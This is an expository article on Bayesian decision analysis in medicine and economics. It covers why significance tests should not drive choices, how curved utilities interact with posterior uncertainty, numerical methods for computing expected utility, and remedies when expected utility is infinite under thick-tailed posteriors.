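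Dakin and Wordsworth, in *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*, describe a Scottish trial of treatments for unexplained infertility. Insemination produced six more live births per 100 women than no treatment, with a p-value of 0.09, and cost £5,604 per additional birth. Surveys have found that people value an additional birth at £10,000 or more, which is at least £4,396 above that cost, so Claxton's rule favours insemination. An analyst who treated the non-significant difference as zero would instead recommend no treatment because it is cheaper.

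Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, make the same argument with a statistician who has to catch a train. One bus arrives in time on 70% of days and another on 67%, and the difference isn't statistically significant. The statistician still has to choose, and should take the first bus. They also calculate the consequences of requiring significance in medicine. In their hypothetical study of 600 men, a model for predicting prostate cancer spares a net nine biopsies per 100 men compared with a biopsy for everyone, if men accept a biopsy at a 10% risk of high-grade cancer, but the p-value is 0.058. If men would accept one at a 7.5% risk, a study would need about 12,000 men to have a reasonable chance of reaching significance.

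Claxton's conclusion about significance holds for every utility function, because the expected-utility rule compares options by their average utility and doesn't use a significance test. The further conclusion that only the mean effect matters requires a linear utility function. Baio (2025), in *Bayesian methods in health technology assessment*, points out that using net benefit as the utility assumes *risk neutrality*, which means being indifferent between an uncertain amount and receiving its average for certain, and that this assumption need not hold.

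A health service can face a curved payoff even if it is risk-neutral. Glynn and Lomas (2023), in *How Uncertainty Matters Under Risk Neutrality*, observe that an expensive treatment displaces other care from a fixed budget, and that the care lost becomes more valuable as the cost rises. Suppose the first £1 million displaced would have bought 50 years of healthy life, and the second 70 years. A treatment certain to cost £1 million then sacrifices 50 years, while one that is equally likely to cost nothing or £2 million sacrifices 60 on average. The service should therefore prefer the predictable cost, even though it values every year of healthy life equally.

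*Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca* argues for caution about replacing standard care. In its example, a model would let doctors withhold antibiotics from feverish children with cancer when their predicted risk of bloodstream infection is below 10%. Many hospitals give antibiotics to every such child, and the paper argues that doctors may reasonably wait until they are confident that the model helps, because retraining staff is expensive and premature adoption could seriously harm patients. Both are consequences, so they belong in the utility function, the first as a cost and the second as a heavier weight on missed infections. Adding a separate demand for confidence would count them twice. The remaining reason for caution is that a decision may be difficult to reverse, which matters when better evidence may soon arrive.

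### Averaging too early

Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, apply the linear case to clinical prediction. Suppose a patient has probability π of a heart attack or some other event. Treatment gains B if the event would have happened and loses H if it would not, so its expected net utility is

πB − (1 − π)H

This is a straight line in π. A doctor should treat when π, or its posterior mean if π is uncertain, is at least z = H/(H + B). A 95% interval around the patient's risk doesn't affect the choice.

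Most prediction models, however, calculate risk from a single best estimate of each coefficient instead of reporting the mean risk. The logistic curve used in these models bends upwards below 50%, so this plug-in risk is too low there, and above 50% it is too high. Sadatsafavi and Riley illustrate this with Sam, a 61-year-old who has had a heart attack. Under one of their priors, Sam's plug-in risk of dying within 30 days is 3.6% and the posterior mean is 4.0%. If the treatment threshold were 3.8%, the two figures would lead to opposite decisions.

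They also built models from random samples of 500 patients in a large heart-attack trial. At a treatment threshold of 2%, using the posterior mean risk instead of the plug-in risk raised a standardised measure of net benefit from 0.025 to 0.030, averaged over four priors. In separate tests on simulated data, the posterior mean did slightly worse at the highest threshold. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees that the posterior mean is best on average only if the model and prior are right. The simulated coefficients did not follow any of the priors, and many of the models had the wrong number of predictors.

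The same mistake can occur one step later, when an analyst averages the inputs to a curved utility function instead of the utility itself. EffTox is a trial design that balances a drug's probability of working, π_E, against its probability of causing serious side effects, π_T. Brock, Billingham and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial*, describe using it to choose a dose of ponatinib, a leukaemia drug. Their utility function was

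u(π_E, π_T) = 1 − [((1 − π_E)/0.60)^p + (π_T/0.70)^p]^(1/p), with p = 2.07

The EffTox utility is zero for a drug with no side effects that works in 40% of patients, and also for a drug that always works but causes serious side effects in 70%. The original EffTox design averages the probabilities of efficacy (π_E) and toxicity (π_T) over the posterior, then calculates the utility of those averages. Brock and colleagues instead calculate the posterior mean of the utility. Because the utility function is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the original score is never lower than this mean, and it usually overstates the value of an uncertain dose.

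That can change which dose is better. Suppose dose A works in 60% of patients, and its rate of serious side effects is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. Dose B works in 55%, with a side-effect rate known to be 20%, which gives a utility of 0.20. Dose A's average side-effect rate is 30%, which gives a utility of 0.22, so dose A seems better. But dose A's utility is 0.32 if the side-effect rate is 10% and 0.03 if it is 50%, and the average of these is 0.18, so dose B is the better choice.

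Brock and colleagues don't report how often the two methods would disagree in practice. They did find that the software can occasionally recommend different doses for the same outcomes, especially early in a trial. After one hypothetical set of outcomes for the first three patients, the mean utilities of the two highest doses were so close that small errors in the numerical integration changed which one the software recommended. After 15 hypothetical patients, the utilities were clearly separated.

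### When people respond differently

So far the harm factor has applied to the average effect. To apply it to each patient's own effect instead, let the individual effects vary normally around θ with standard deviation τ. The effect on a randomly chosen patient then has mean μ and variance σ² + τ², and every formula above still works with σ replaced by √(σ² + τ²).

With τ = 0.30, the total standard deviation in the imprecise example rises from 0.485 to 0.57, and the expected harm L rises from 0.056 to 0.081. With k = 5, expected utility falls from 0.18 to 0.075 in the imprecise example and from 0.595 to 0.55 in the precise one. The chance that a given patient does worse on the programme is 24% in the imprecise example and 7% in the precise one. If utility is linear, individual variation makes no difference to expected utility.

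A larger trial reduces σ but does not change τ. If a perfect trial showed that the average effect was exactly 0.40, the expected utility with τ = 0.30 would still be 0.35, since about 9% of patients would get worse.

Whether to include τ depends on whose outcome the utility function describes. If it describes the average outcome of 1,000 patients, individual differences largely cancel and add only τ²/1,000 to the variance. An error in the estimate of θ affects every patient in the same direction, so it does not cancel. Markov finds the same pattern in investments held for a long time. The variance from day-to-day fluctuations grows in proportion to the holding period, while the variance from not knowing the true mean return grows with the square of the holding period.

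Thoma (2024), in *Cost‐Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, argues that ranking treatments by expected cost per year of healthy life imposes risk neutrality on patients who may not be risk neutral about their own health. Glynn and Lomas doubt that people's attitudes to their own risks carry over to decisions about a whole population, and say that the studies used to value health states should already take those attitudes into account. A standard gamble accounts for a patient's attitude to risk in the quality of a health state, but not for their attitude to an uncertain number of years. In the rehabilitation programme, a harm factor is used because a setback is bad for the patient who suffers it, which favours applying the factor to each person's effect.

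The hospital then needs a value for τ, which is hard to estimate because a trial that gives each patient either the programme or usual care can't show how the same patient would have done on the other. The hospital can still calculate how large τ would have to be to change its decision. With k = 5 and no fixed cost, expected utility reaches zero at τ = 0.40 in the imprecise example and at τ = 0.90 in the precise one.

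## Computing the integral numerically

The exact formulas apply only to a normal posterior and a few simple utility curves. In other cases, a computer can approximate expected utility by evaluating the utility function at many effect sizes and taking a weighted average. The imprecise example with a harm factor of 5 and no fixed cost is a good test because the exact formula gives an expected utility of 0.1768.

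### A grid in a spreadsheet

With one unknown effect and a known density, four steps are enough.

1. In column A, list effect sizes from −2.00 to 2.80 in steps of 0.05. This covers about five standard deviations on each side of the mean.
2. In column B, calculate the height of the posterior density at each effect size.
3. In column C, calculate the utility at each effect size.
4. Multiply B by C in each row, add up the products, and divide by the sum of column B.

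The 97 rows give 0.1773. Reducing the step to 0.01 gives 0.1768, so a spreadsheet copes with the integral more easily than Hopkins suggests.

Because of the division in step 4, column B can hold any multiple of the density. An analyst can therefore enter the prior times the likelihood, whatever their shapes, without working out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the utility function jumps exactly at a grid point, that row should use the average of the utilities on either side of the jump. Without this averaging, the probability of a benefit would be wrong by about 0.015 with a step of 0.05.

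The number of cells grows quickly with the number of unknowns. A grid with 97 values for each unknown has about 9,400 cells for two unknowns and more than eight billion for five.

### Gaussian quadrature

A *quadrature rule* approximates an integral by a weighted sum of the function's values at chosen points. *Gauss–Hermite quadrature* is designed for averages over a normal distribution. It places n points at μ + σxᵢ and gives them weights wᵢ:

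EU ≈ Σ wᵢ u(μ + σxᵢ)

Standard tables list the points and weights that make the answer exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2n − 1. With three points, the xᵢ are −√3, 0 and √3, and the weights are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. In the imprecise example, these points are effects of −0.44, 0.40 and 1.24, with utilities of −2.20, 0.40 and 1.24. Their weighted average is 0.107, well below the correct 0.177.

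Using more points helps much less than one might expect. The table compares three utility functions, including a step function that equals 1 for any benefit and 0 otherwise.

| Imprecise example | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, r = 2 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Harm factor k = 5 | 0.127 | 0.166 | 0.168 | 0.177 |
| Step at zero | 0.767 | 0.845 | 0.761 | 0.795 |

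A low-degree polynomial closely approximates the exponential curve, so five points are plenty. The approximation is poor for curves with a sharp bend or a jump. If the curve is a step at zero, moving one point across zero changes the answer by that point's entire weight.

The 10-point and 20-point answers for the harm factor differ by only 0.002, but both are too low by about 0.01. An analyst who doubled the number of points from 10 to 20 could therefore wrongly conclude that the calculation had converged. The 8-point answer, 0.178, happens to be closer to the true value than the 20-point answer.

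Kazashi, Suzuki and Goda (2022), in *Sub-optimality of Gauss–Hermite quadrature and optimality of the trapezoidal rule*, tested Gauss–Hermite quadrature on |x|, which has the same kind of kink. Doubling the number of points roughly halved the Gauss–Hermite error, but cut the error of an equally spaced grid by a factor of about 3.5. They also proved that the spacing of the points causes the slow convergence, so different weights can't fix it. Trefethen (2021), in *Exactness of quadrature formulas*, explains that many of the points lie too far out to matter. With 100 points, about half have weights smaller than the computer's rounding error. Exactness for high-degree polynomials is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on other functions.

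Splitting the range at the kink and integrating each side separately solves this. *Gauss–Legendre quadrature*, the version for a finite interval, works well here because the utility times the density is smooth on each side. Five points between −2.00 and 0 and five between 0 and 2.80 give 0.176. Ten on each side give 0.1768, correct to four decimal places. The split matters because the Gauss–Legendre error shrinks exponentially for smooth functions, but only in proportion to 1/n² when there is a kink inside the interval (Liu, 2025, *Asymptotic Error Analysis of Gauss Quadrature for Nonsmooth Functions*).

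### Averaging over posterior draws

Most real models have many unknowns, such as a baseline for each hospital and the variation among patients. Software like Stan then represents the posterior by thousands of simulated values, or *posterior draws*. To estimate expected utility, the analyst applies the utility function to the effect θₛ in each of the S draws and averages the results:

EU ≈ (1/S) Σ u(θₛ)

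As before, the analyst must apply a curved utility function before averaging, not after. Kinks and steps need no special treatment.

The price is random error, since another set of draws would give a slightly different average. The *Monte Carlo standard error* measures this:

MCSE = (standard deviation of the utilities) / √(effective sample size)

Stan produces its draws by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which generates each draw from the one before, so neighbouring draws are usually similar. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent draws that would estimate the average equally well. Stan's *Posterior Analysis* defines it as S/(1 + 2Σρₜ), where S is the number of draws and ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart. If the correlation is 0.5 at one step and halves with each further step, 4,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 1,333.

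The analyst should calculate both quantities for the utilities rather than for θ. Two estimates from the same chains can have different effective sample sizes (*For how many iterations should we run*, 2023). In the imprecise example with k = 5, the standard deviations also differ, at 0.485 for θ and 0.99 for the utilities. With 4,000 independent draws, the Monte Carlo standard error is therefore 0.008 for the mean effect and 0.016 for the expected utility.

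### When the error is small enough

A standard error of 0.016 is harmless if the programme is free, because the expected utility of 0.177 is 11 standard errors above zero. With a fixed cost of 0.20, the expected utility is −0.023, only 1.5 standard errors below zero. About 7% of runs would then produce a positive average, which would wrongly favour the programme. With about 16,500 independent draws, the expected utility would be three standard errors below zero.

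Vehtari (2020), in *How many iterations to run and how many digits to report*, notes that halving the error takes four times as many draws. He suggests that Stan's default of 4,000 draws usually gives nearly two significant digits for a posterior mean. *Exact local queries for pseudo-marginal Markov chains* (2026) instead fixes a tolerance in advance, allowing a Monte Carlo standard error of at most 0.02 for the mean of a difference. The 4,000 draws here would meet that tolerance but still leave the 7% chance of choosing the wrong action. For a decision, the error should be small compared with the gap between the best two actions.

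The analyst can also stop if the gap is tiny, because the choice then barely matters. A wrong choice here would lower expected utility by only 0.023, and with a 7% chance of making it, the expected loss from using 4,000 draws is less than 0.002.

The standard error is meaningful only if the chains have reached the posterior. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019), by Vehtari and four colleagues, recommends running at least four chains and checking that R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, is below 1.01. It also recommends an effective sample size of at least 400, but that is a minimum for trusting the diagnostics, and a precise estimate may need more. In the imprecise example, 400 effective draws would leave a standard error of 0.05.

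### Comparing actions on the same draws

Suppose the hospital could also offer a shorter programme with 80% of the full programme's effect, whether good or bad. The full programme costs 0.10 and the shorter one 0.05. The full programme has an expected utility of 0.077 and the shorter one 0.091, so the shorter programme is better by 0.015.

For independent draws, the variance of the estimated difference is

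[Var(u_A) + Var(u_B) − 2 Cov(u_A, u_B)] / S

If the analyst uses a separate set of 4,000 draws for each programme, the covariance is zero and the standard error of the difference is 0.020, which is larger than the difference itself. If the analyst uses the same draws for both programmes, a set with unusually many harmful effects lowers both averages, so the standard error falls to 0.003. Separate sets would have to be 41 times as large to give the same standard error.

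*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) proves that the gain depends on this covariance when researchers compare policies in simulated economies. *Sparse mean localization by information theory* (2017) notes that shared random numbers sometimes fail to reduce the variance. They increase it if one action does well when the other does badly.

Using the same random draws for every action helps most when the actions are similar. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) compares simulated populations with and without a programme to prevent severe bleeding after childbirth. The paired results were more closely correlated when the programme reached 10% of women than when it reached 90%, because the smaller programme changed less. Using the same random seed worked less well than matching the random numbers event by event. Posterior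 draws avoid that complication because the analyst can calculate every action's utility from the same saved values of θ.

### Reweighting draws for a new prior or a rare harm

A second hospital may accept the trial data but hold a different prior. *Importance sampling* lets it reuse the first hospital's draws by giving each one a weight:

wₛ = (new prior at θₛ) / (old prior at θₛ)

EU ≈ Σ wₛu(θₛ) / Σ wₛ

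Suppose the imprecise posterior came from a flat prior, and the second hospital's prior is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.60. The weights are larger for draws near zero, and expected utility falls from 0.177 to 0.004. The Monte Carlo standard error is about 0.013, so the reweighted draws can't establish whether expected utility is positive or negative. This example has only one unknown, so a grid can compute the integral precisely enough to determine the sign.

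The lecture notes *Monte Carlo Integration and Variance Reduction* give the effective number of draws as S/(1 + Var(w)), with the weights w scaled to average one. For this prior, 4,000 independent draws have an effective number of about 3,400. A strongly sceptical prior, with a mean of −0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20, would reduce that to about 535, because few of the original draws lie where that prior is concentrated.

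Importance sampling can also help with rare, severe harms. Suppose the hospital adds a penalty of 50 if the effect is below −1.00. An effect that low has a probability of only 0.19%, but the penalty lowers expected utility by 0.097. About eight of 4,000 draws would fall in that region, and because that number varies by chance, the estimated penalty has a standard error of 0.035. The analyst can instead sample from a normal distribution centred on −1.00, with the same standard deviation as the posterior, and weight each draw by the posterior density divided by the sampling density. About half the draws then fall below −1.00, and the standard error drops to 0.003. Ordinary sampling would need more than 150 times as many draws for the same accuracy.

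Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, cautions that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce infinite variance. This can happen when the sampling distribution has thinner tails than the posterior. Rare draws from the far tail then receive very large weights, and the average depends almost entirely on whether any of them appear.

### The Laplace approximation

The *Laplace approximation* replaces the posterior with a normal distribution. Its centre is the posterior's highest point, θ̂, and its variance comes from how sharply the log density curves there:

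σ² = −1 / [d² log p(θ | data)/dθ²], evaluated at θ̂

The analyst can then use the exact formulas or draw values from the normal distribution. This method needs only one search for the posterior's highest point, and it is usually accurate when there are plenty of data and the posterior is nearly symmetric.

With few data, the Laplace approximation can badly misjudge the risk of harm. If one of 20 patients has a serious side effect and the prior is flat between 0 and 1, the posterior for the side-effect risk peaks at 5.0% but has a mean of 9.1%. The approximation has a mean of 5.0%, so a penalty proportional to the risk would be 45% too small. It also gives a 15% probability to negative risks, which are impossible.

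Stan avoids impossible values by applying the approximation on a scale without limits, which for a probability is the log odds. On that scale, the estimated mean risk is about 10.9%, which is now too high. With ten side effects in 200 patients, the original approximation has a much smaller error. It still gives 5.0%, and the exact mean is 5.4%.

### Utility that depends on future outcomes

Stan's *Decision Analysis* works through a four-step example of a choice in which utility depends on outcomes instead of an average effect. A commuter can walk, cycle, take public transport or take a cab, and has recorded the time and cost of about 200 trips.

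1. **Actions and outcomes.** The actions are the four ways of travelling. Each outcome is a cost c in dollars and a time t in hours.
2. **Probabilities.** The logarithms of time and cost follow normal distributions, with a separate mean and standard deviation for each way of travelling. Stan estimates these from the recorded trips.
3. **Utility.** The commuter values an hour at $25, so u(c, t) = −(c + 25t). A cab ride that costs $18 and takes 0.4 hours has a utility of −28, and a free walk of 1.2 hours has a utility of −30.
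4. **Choice.** For every posterior draw, the program simulates one trip by each way of travelling and calculates its utility. The commuter picks the way with the highest average.

One simulated trip per draw is enough, because averaging over the trips and draws together gives the same expected utility as first averaging over the trips within each draw. The guide uses a linear utility as a simplification and suggests adding a penalty for arriving late. A less obvious problem is that the lognormal model's true expected cost and time are infinite because its standard deviations have no upper limit, even though any finite set of draws has a finite average.

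Simulating outcomes adds noise that a formula can sometimes remove. In the earlier mobility example, patients who score above 1 can live at home. Under the imprecise posterior, simulating one patient for each of 4,000 draws estimates the share who can live at home with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Averaging the exact share for each draw, Φ(θₛ − 1), reduces the error to 0.24 points, as much as simulating with nine times as many draws would.

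A true nested simulation is necessary when the decision-maker will choose only after seeing future data. The outer loop simulates possible data, and the inner loop estimates each action's expected utility given those data. Taking the larger of two noisy estimates biases the result upward. Suppose that, after a simulated trial, the programme and usual care both have an expected utility of zero, and the programme's utilities have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 inner draws, the programme's estimated expected utility has a standard error of 0.10. The larger of this estimate and zero averages 0.04, so having the choice appears to be worth 0.04 when it is worth nothing. Adding more outer simulations doesn't remove this bias. Reducing it to 0.004 takes 10,000 inner draws for every simulated trial.

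Shen and Huan (2026), in *Mean-Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, analyse the related problem of estimating how much a researcher will learn about unknown quantities from an experiment. The bias of the nested Monte Carlo estimate is inversely proportional to the number of inner draws, while its variance depends mainly on the number of outer draws. Using the same N draws in both loops cuts the number of runs of a computationally demanding physical model from about N² to N, and they report that this typically adds little bias.

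### Choosing a dose

When the action is a number, such as a dose d, the analyst looks for the value that maximises the average over the draws:

(1/S) Σ u(d, θₛ)

Suppose the hospital can vary the length d of the rehabilitation programme, where d = 1 is the standard length. The effect is proportional to length, and the cost is 0.10d² because longer programmes are increasingly hard to staff. In the imprecise example with k = 5, the expected utility is 0.177d − 0.10d². The best length is 0.88 times the standard, with an expected utility of 0.078.

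With 4,000 draws, the estimate of the best length has a standard error of 0.08. An error that large lowers expected utility by only about 0.0006 because the curve is nearly flat at its peak. This holds only if every length is evaluated with the same draws. With fresh draws for each length, the estimated difference in expected utility between lengths 0.88 and 0.93 has a standard error of 0.02, while the true difference is about 0.0002, so a search routine would be following noise. Shen and Huan also use common samples to smooth their search over experimental designs.

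Stan's guide suggests entering the continuous choice as data and having a separate optimiser run the program repeatedly. It warns that the search can be difficult without gradients, which Stan isn't set up to supply for this purpose. If the choice doesn't alter the posterior, as in the programme-length example, the analyst can fit the model once and evaluate every length on the saved draws.

You can check the optimiser on a problem with a known answer. Keller and colleagues consider a loss of C₁ for each unit by which the chosen number is too low and C₂ for each unit by which it is too high. The best choice is the value that θ falls below with posterior probability C₁/(C₁ + C₂). If C₂ is five times C₁, this probability is one in six, and in the imprecise example the optimiser should return about −0.07.

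| Method | Cost | Handles well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally spaced grid | A few hundred evaluations for one unknown | Any utility curve and any known density | The number of cells explodes as unknowns are added |
| Gauss–Hermite quadrature | Often 5 to 20 evaluations | Smooth curves and normal posteriors | Slow, erratic convergence at a kink or step |
| Averaging over draws | Thousands of draws from a fitted model | Many unknowns and any utility curve | Few draws land on rare harms, and accuracy improves slowly |
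| Importance sampling | One weight per draw | A modest change of prior, or a known rare harm | A few draws carry most of the weight |
| Laplace approximation | One search for the posterior's peak | Large samples and nearly symmetric posteriors | Misjudges skewed posteriors |
| Nested simulation | Outer draws times inner draws | Choices made after future data arrive | Too few inner draws make the choice look too valuable |

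## When the integral is infinite or the posterior is approximate

A grid or a set of posterior draws always gives a finite expected utility, even when the true value is infinite. The true value can be infinite when the posterior's tails are only slightly thicker than those of a normal distribution.

### How fast the tails must fall

Expected utility exists only if the tails of the posterior fall faster than the utility function grows, so that

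∫ |u(θ)| p(θ | data) dθ < ∞

The exact formula for exponential utility works because the tails of a normal distribution fall faster than any exponential curve grows. Many posteriors have thicker tails, usually because the analyst has to estimate the variation among patients as well as the effect. Suppose n patients' responses follow a normal distribution, and the analyst uses the standard vague prior for its unknown mean and variance. The posterior of the mean is normal for any given variance, but averaging over the possible variances produces a *Student t distribution* with ν = n − 1 *degrees of freedom*. Its density far from the centre falls only as a power of the distance, 1/|θ|^(ν+1). *Subjective Expectations and Asset-Return Puzzles* (Weitzman, 2007) describes the same thickening when investors are unsure how much growth rates vary.

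| How utility behaves for extreme effects | Expected utility under a Student t posterior |
|---|---|
| Levels off, as in an S-shaped curve | Always finite |
| Grows in proportion to θ, as with a harm factor | Finite if ν is above 1 |
| Grows in proportion to θ² | Finite if ν is above 2 |
| Falls exponentially for harms | Minus infinity for every ν |

Suppose the posterior in the imprecise example is a Student t with 10 degrees of freedom, as a study of 11 patients might give, with the same centre of 0.40 and a scale of 0.485. It looks almost the same as before, with a 90% interval of −0.48 to 1.28 instead of −0.40 to 1.20 and a 21% probability of harm instead of 20%. Expected utility falls from 0.18 to 0.12 with a harm factor of 5, and from 0.14 to minus infinity with the exponential curve and r = 2.

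As effects get more harmful, the density at first falls faster than the disutility grows, so their product shrinks. Beyond an effect of about −4.6, the product grows without limit, which makes the integral infinite. With 100 degrees of freedom and the same scale, this growth starts at about −50. Adding patients therefore moves the turning point further out but doesn't make the integral finite.

A hospital that took the result literally would reject the programme no matter how large its average benefit. It also couldn't choose between two programmes that both had an expected utility of minus infinity. The medical director's own curve doesn't have this problem because it is linear for harms.

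Ratios cause similar problems. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013), in *Economics meets statistics*, point out that if x follows a Student t distribution, e^x has no finite moments. A Student t posterior for a log hazard ratio therefore implies an infinite mean hazard ratio, even if the median is 0.5. Fabrizi and Trivisano (2012), in *Bayesian Estimation of Log-Normal Means with Finite Quadratic Expected Loss*, found a related problem with log-normal outcomes in biostatistics. The mean of such an outcome depends exponentially on the variance of its logarithm, and under many popular priors for this variance, the posterior of the mean has no finite moments.

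### Why simulation hides the problem

In the Student t example, an effect below −4.6 has a probability of less than one in a million, so 4,000 draws will almost never include one. Those draws would typically give an expected utility of about 0.08 with a Monte Carlo standard error of about 0.01, which seems to support adopting a free programme.

A plot of the running average sometimes shows a warning sign, in which the average settles near 0.08, drops suddenly when an extreme draw arrives, and rises slowly as ordinary draws dilute it. An effect of −3 has a utility of −201, so one such draw lowers the average of 4,000 draws by 0.05. But only about 7% of runs of 4,000 draws contain an effect of −3 or worse, and the average would usually take hundreds of millions of draws to turn negative.

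Stan's *pareto diagnostics* shows that the usual checks can miss a mean that doesn't exist or a variance that is infinite. Its example simulates 4,000 draws from Student t distributions with between 1 and 3 degrees of freedom. R̂ is 1.0 for all of them, and the main effective sample size is about 2,300. With 1 degree of freedom, the draws average 0.33 with a reported standard error of 1.5, although the distribution has no mean. With 2 degrees of freedom, the reported standard error is only 0.054, although the variance is infinite.

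*Pareto k̂* is a more useful check. It describes how thick the tail is by fitting a standard curve to the most extreme draws. A value of at least 0.5 indicates infinite variance, and a value of at least 1 indicates an infinite mean. In Stan's example, k̂ is 0.52 with 2 degrees of freedom and 1.0 with 1 degree of freedom. When k̂ is between 0.5 and about 0.7, replacing the extreme draws with values from the fitted curve can still give a usable average. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) recommends also checking k̂ for the quantity being averaged, here the utility.

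Even that would only partly reveal the problem. For the exponential utilities in the hospital's example, 4,000 draws would usually give a k̂ of about 0.6. This value correctly indicates that the standard error is unreliable, but it wrongly suggests that the mean is finite. The diagnostic extrapolates from the draws, and few of them are much below −2. An analyst who combines an exponential utility with a Student t posterior should therefore check the tails algebraically.

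### Geweke's result and later responses

Economists met this problem with *power utility*, their usual function for consumption c:

u(c) = c^(1−α) / (1 − α)

Here α measures aversion to risk. If α is above 1 and x is the logarithm of consumption, this equals −e^(−(α−1)x)/(α − 1), which is exponential utility in x up to a constant factor. Geweke showed in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) that small changes in the assumed distributions or in people's prior information can make expected utility cease to exist. Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues explain in *On the stability of the CRRA utility under high degrees of uncertainty* (2011) that if log consumption follows a Student t distribution instead of a normal one, expected utility does not exist for any α other than 1.

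They also report Geweke's argument that under Bayesian learning, expected utility does not exist even when consumption is lognormal, whatever prior people start from. That can't be true of every prior, because if the prior rules out variances above some limit, the tails stay thin enough for expected utility to exist.

One response is to change the utility function. In Martin Weitzman's 2009 work on climate change, thick tails and power utility imply that people should give up any amount of consumption today to reduce a future catastrophe. Weitzman avoided this by setting a minimum level of consumption, but the answer then depended on a number that is hard to know. Ikefuji and colleagues argue that power utility may fit well at ordinary levels of consumption and still be wrong near zero. They replace it with exponential utility, or with a function they call Pareto utility, and report that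 the resulting climate policies are robust to reasonable changes in the inputs.

Exponential utility works in their model because consumption can't be negative, so 1 − e^(−rc) stays between 0 and 1. The hospital's θ has no such lower limit, so the same function fails there.

Ñíguez and colleagues keep power utility and change the distribution. They multiply a normal density by a polynomial, which allows skewness and more frequent large deviations. The far tails still fall nearly as fast as a normal distribution's, so expected utility exists for every α. This approach assumes that the most extreme outcomes are that rare. The density can be negative in places unless the analyst restricts the polynomial's coefficients.

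### Choosing a remedy

The hospital could rule out effects below some limit, or it could hold utility constant below that limit. The table gives the expected utility of the free programme under each remedy, using the exponential curve with r = 2 and the Student t posterior with 10 degrees of freedom.

| Limit | Worse effects ruled out | Utility constant beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.084 | 0.076 |
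| −5 | 0.056 | 0.053 |
| −10 | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| −15 | −31 | −91 |

**Limiting effects to possible values** assumes that the analyst knows which values are impossible, which is often easy. If the lowest and highest scores on a mobility test are four standard deviations apart, the average effect can't be below −4. Adoption is the better choice with any limit between −2 and −5, so the hospital doesn't need to choose the limit precisely. Financial losses and hazard ratios often have no natural limit.

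**Bounded utility** assumes that beyond some point, further harm makes almost no difference. It is the only remedy that works for every distribution. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, illustrate this with the St. Petersburg lottery, which pays 2ⁿ dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ and so has an infinite average payoff. Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility makes the expected utility finite, but a lottery with faster-growing prizes makes it infinite again.

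A bound needn't distort the utility of plausible effects. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) notes that for any utility function and any finite interval, some bounded function agrees with it on that interval. But the table shows that a very distant bound helps little in practice. With the limit at −10, the hospital would reject the programme because of effects near −10, or a loss of about 150 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15.

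**Thinner tails** require assuming more knowledge about the variance. Treating the estimated variance as exact restores the normal posterior and gives an expected utility of 0.14, about twice the value from any limit between −2 and −5. A less drastic option is a prior that makes very large variances improbable, such as the generalised inverse Gaussian distribution that Fabrizi and Trivisano propose for their lognormal problem.

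Thinning the tails is harder to defend when the data show thick tails. Chen and Wang list studies of catastrophic losses in which the probability of exceeding a loss x falls roughly as 1/x^a. The estimated exponent a ranges from 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes and from 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents, and the mean is infinite whenever a is 1 or less. Chen and Wang warn that bounding such models or thinning their tails can give varying or misleading results. In the hospital's case, the thick tail comes from not knowing the variance and includes effects that no programme could have. Limiting the range of effects is therefore the most defensible remedy, provided the analyst checks that the choice doesn't depend on the exact limit.

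For hazard ratios, it is better to assign utility to the number of deaths than to the ratio. The share of patients who die lies between 0 and 1, so the expected number of deaths is finite under any posterior.

### When the posterior is only approximate

For a model with thousands of unknowns, Markov chain Monte Carlo may take too long. *Variational inference* instead chooses a simpler distribution q, often one that treats all the unknowns as independent. It picks the member of the chosen family with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the posterior p:

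KL(q, p) = ∫ q(θ) log[q(θ) / p(θ | data)] dθ

Here θ stands for all the unknowns together. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, but a small value doesn't guarantee a good decision.

Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, gives an example with four unknowns in two pairs, with a correlation of 0.70 within one pair and 0.35 within the other. An approximation that keeps only the stronger correlation has a divergence of 0.07, while one that keeps only the weaker has a divergence of 0.62. If the task is to estimate a quantity that depends on the weaker correlation, with squared error as the loss, the correct answer is 1.35. The second approximation gives this answer exactly, but the first, despite being closer overall, gives 1.00, for a regret of 0.12.

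Plummer also calculates how much an approximation would have to change before the decision changed. Moving the mean of a normal approximation from m to a requires a divergence of at least

(a − m)² / (2s²)

where s is its standard deviation. If utility is linear and the programme has a fixed cost of 0.20, the choice changes when the mean drops to 0.20. That takes a divergence of 0.085 in the imprecise example and 1.10 in the precise one. If the true posterior is closer than this to the approximation, the hospital will make the right choice. However, this guarantee uses KL(p, q), whereas variational inference minimises KL(q, p), so a good variational fit doesn't establish it.

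### Fitting the approximation to the decision

*Loss-calibrated inference* takes the decision into account when choosing q. Simon Lacoste-Julien and two colleagues proposed it for variational inference in 2011, and demonstrated it on classification problems. It requires positive utilities and starts from an inequality that holds for every q:

log EU(a) ≥ −KL(q, p) + ∫ q(θ) log u(a, θ) dθ

The first term on the right is larger when the approximation q is closer to the posterior. The second is larger when q gives more weight to values of θ at which the chosen action has high utility. The algorithm either alternates between improving q for the current action and choosing the best action for the current q, or adjusts both together.

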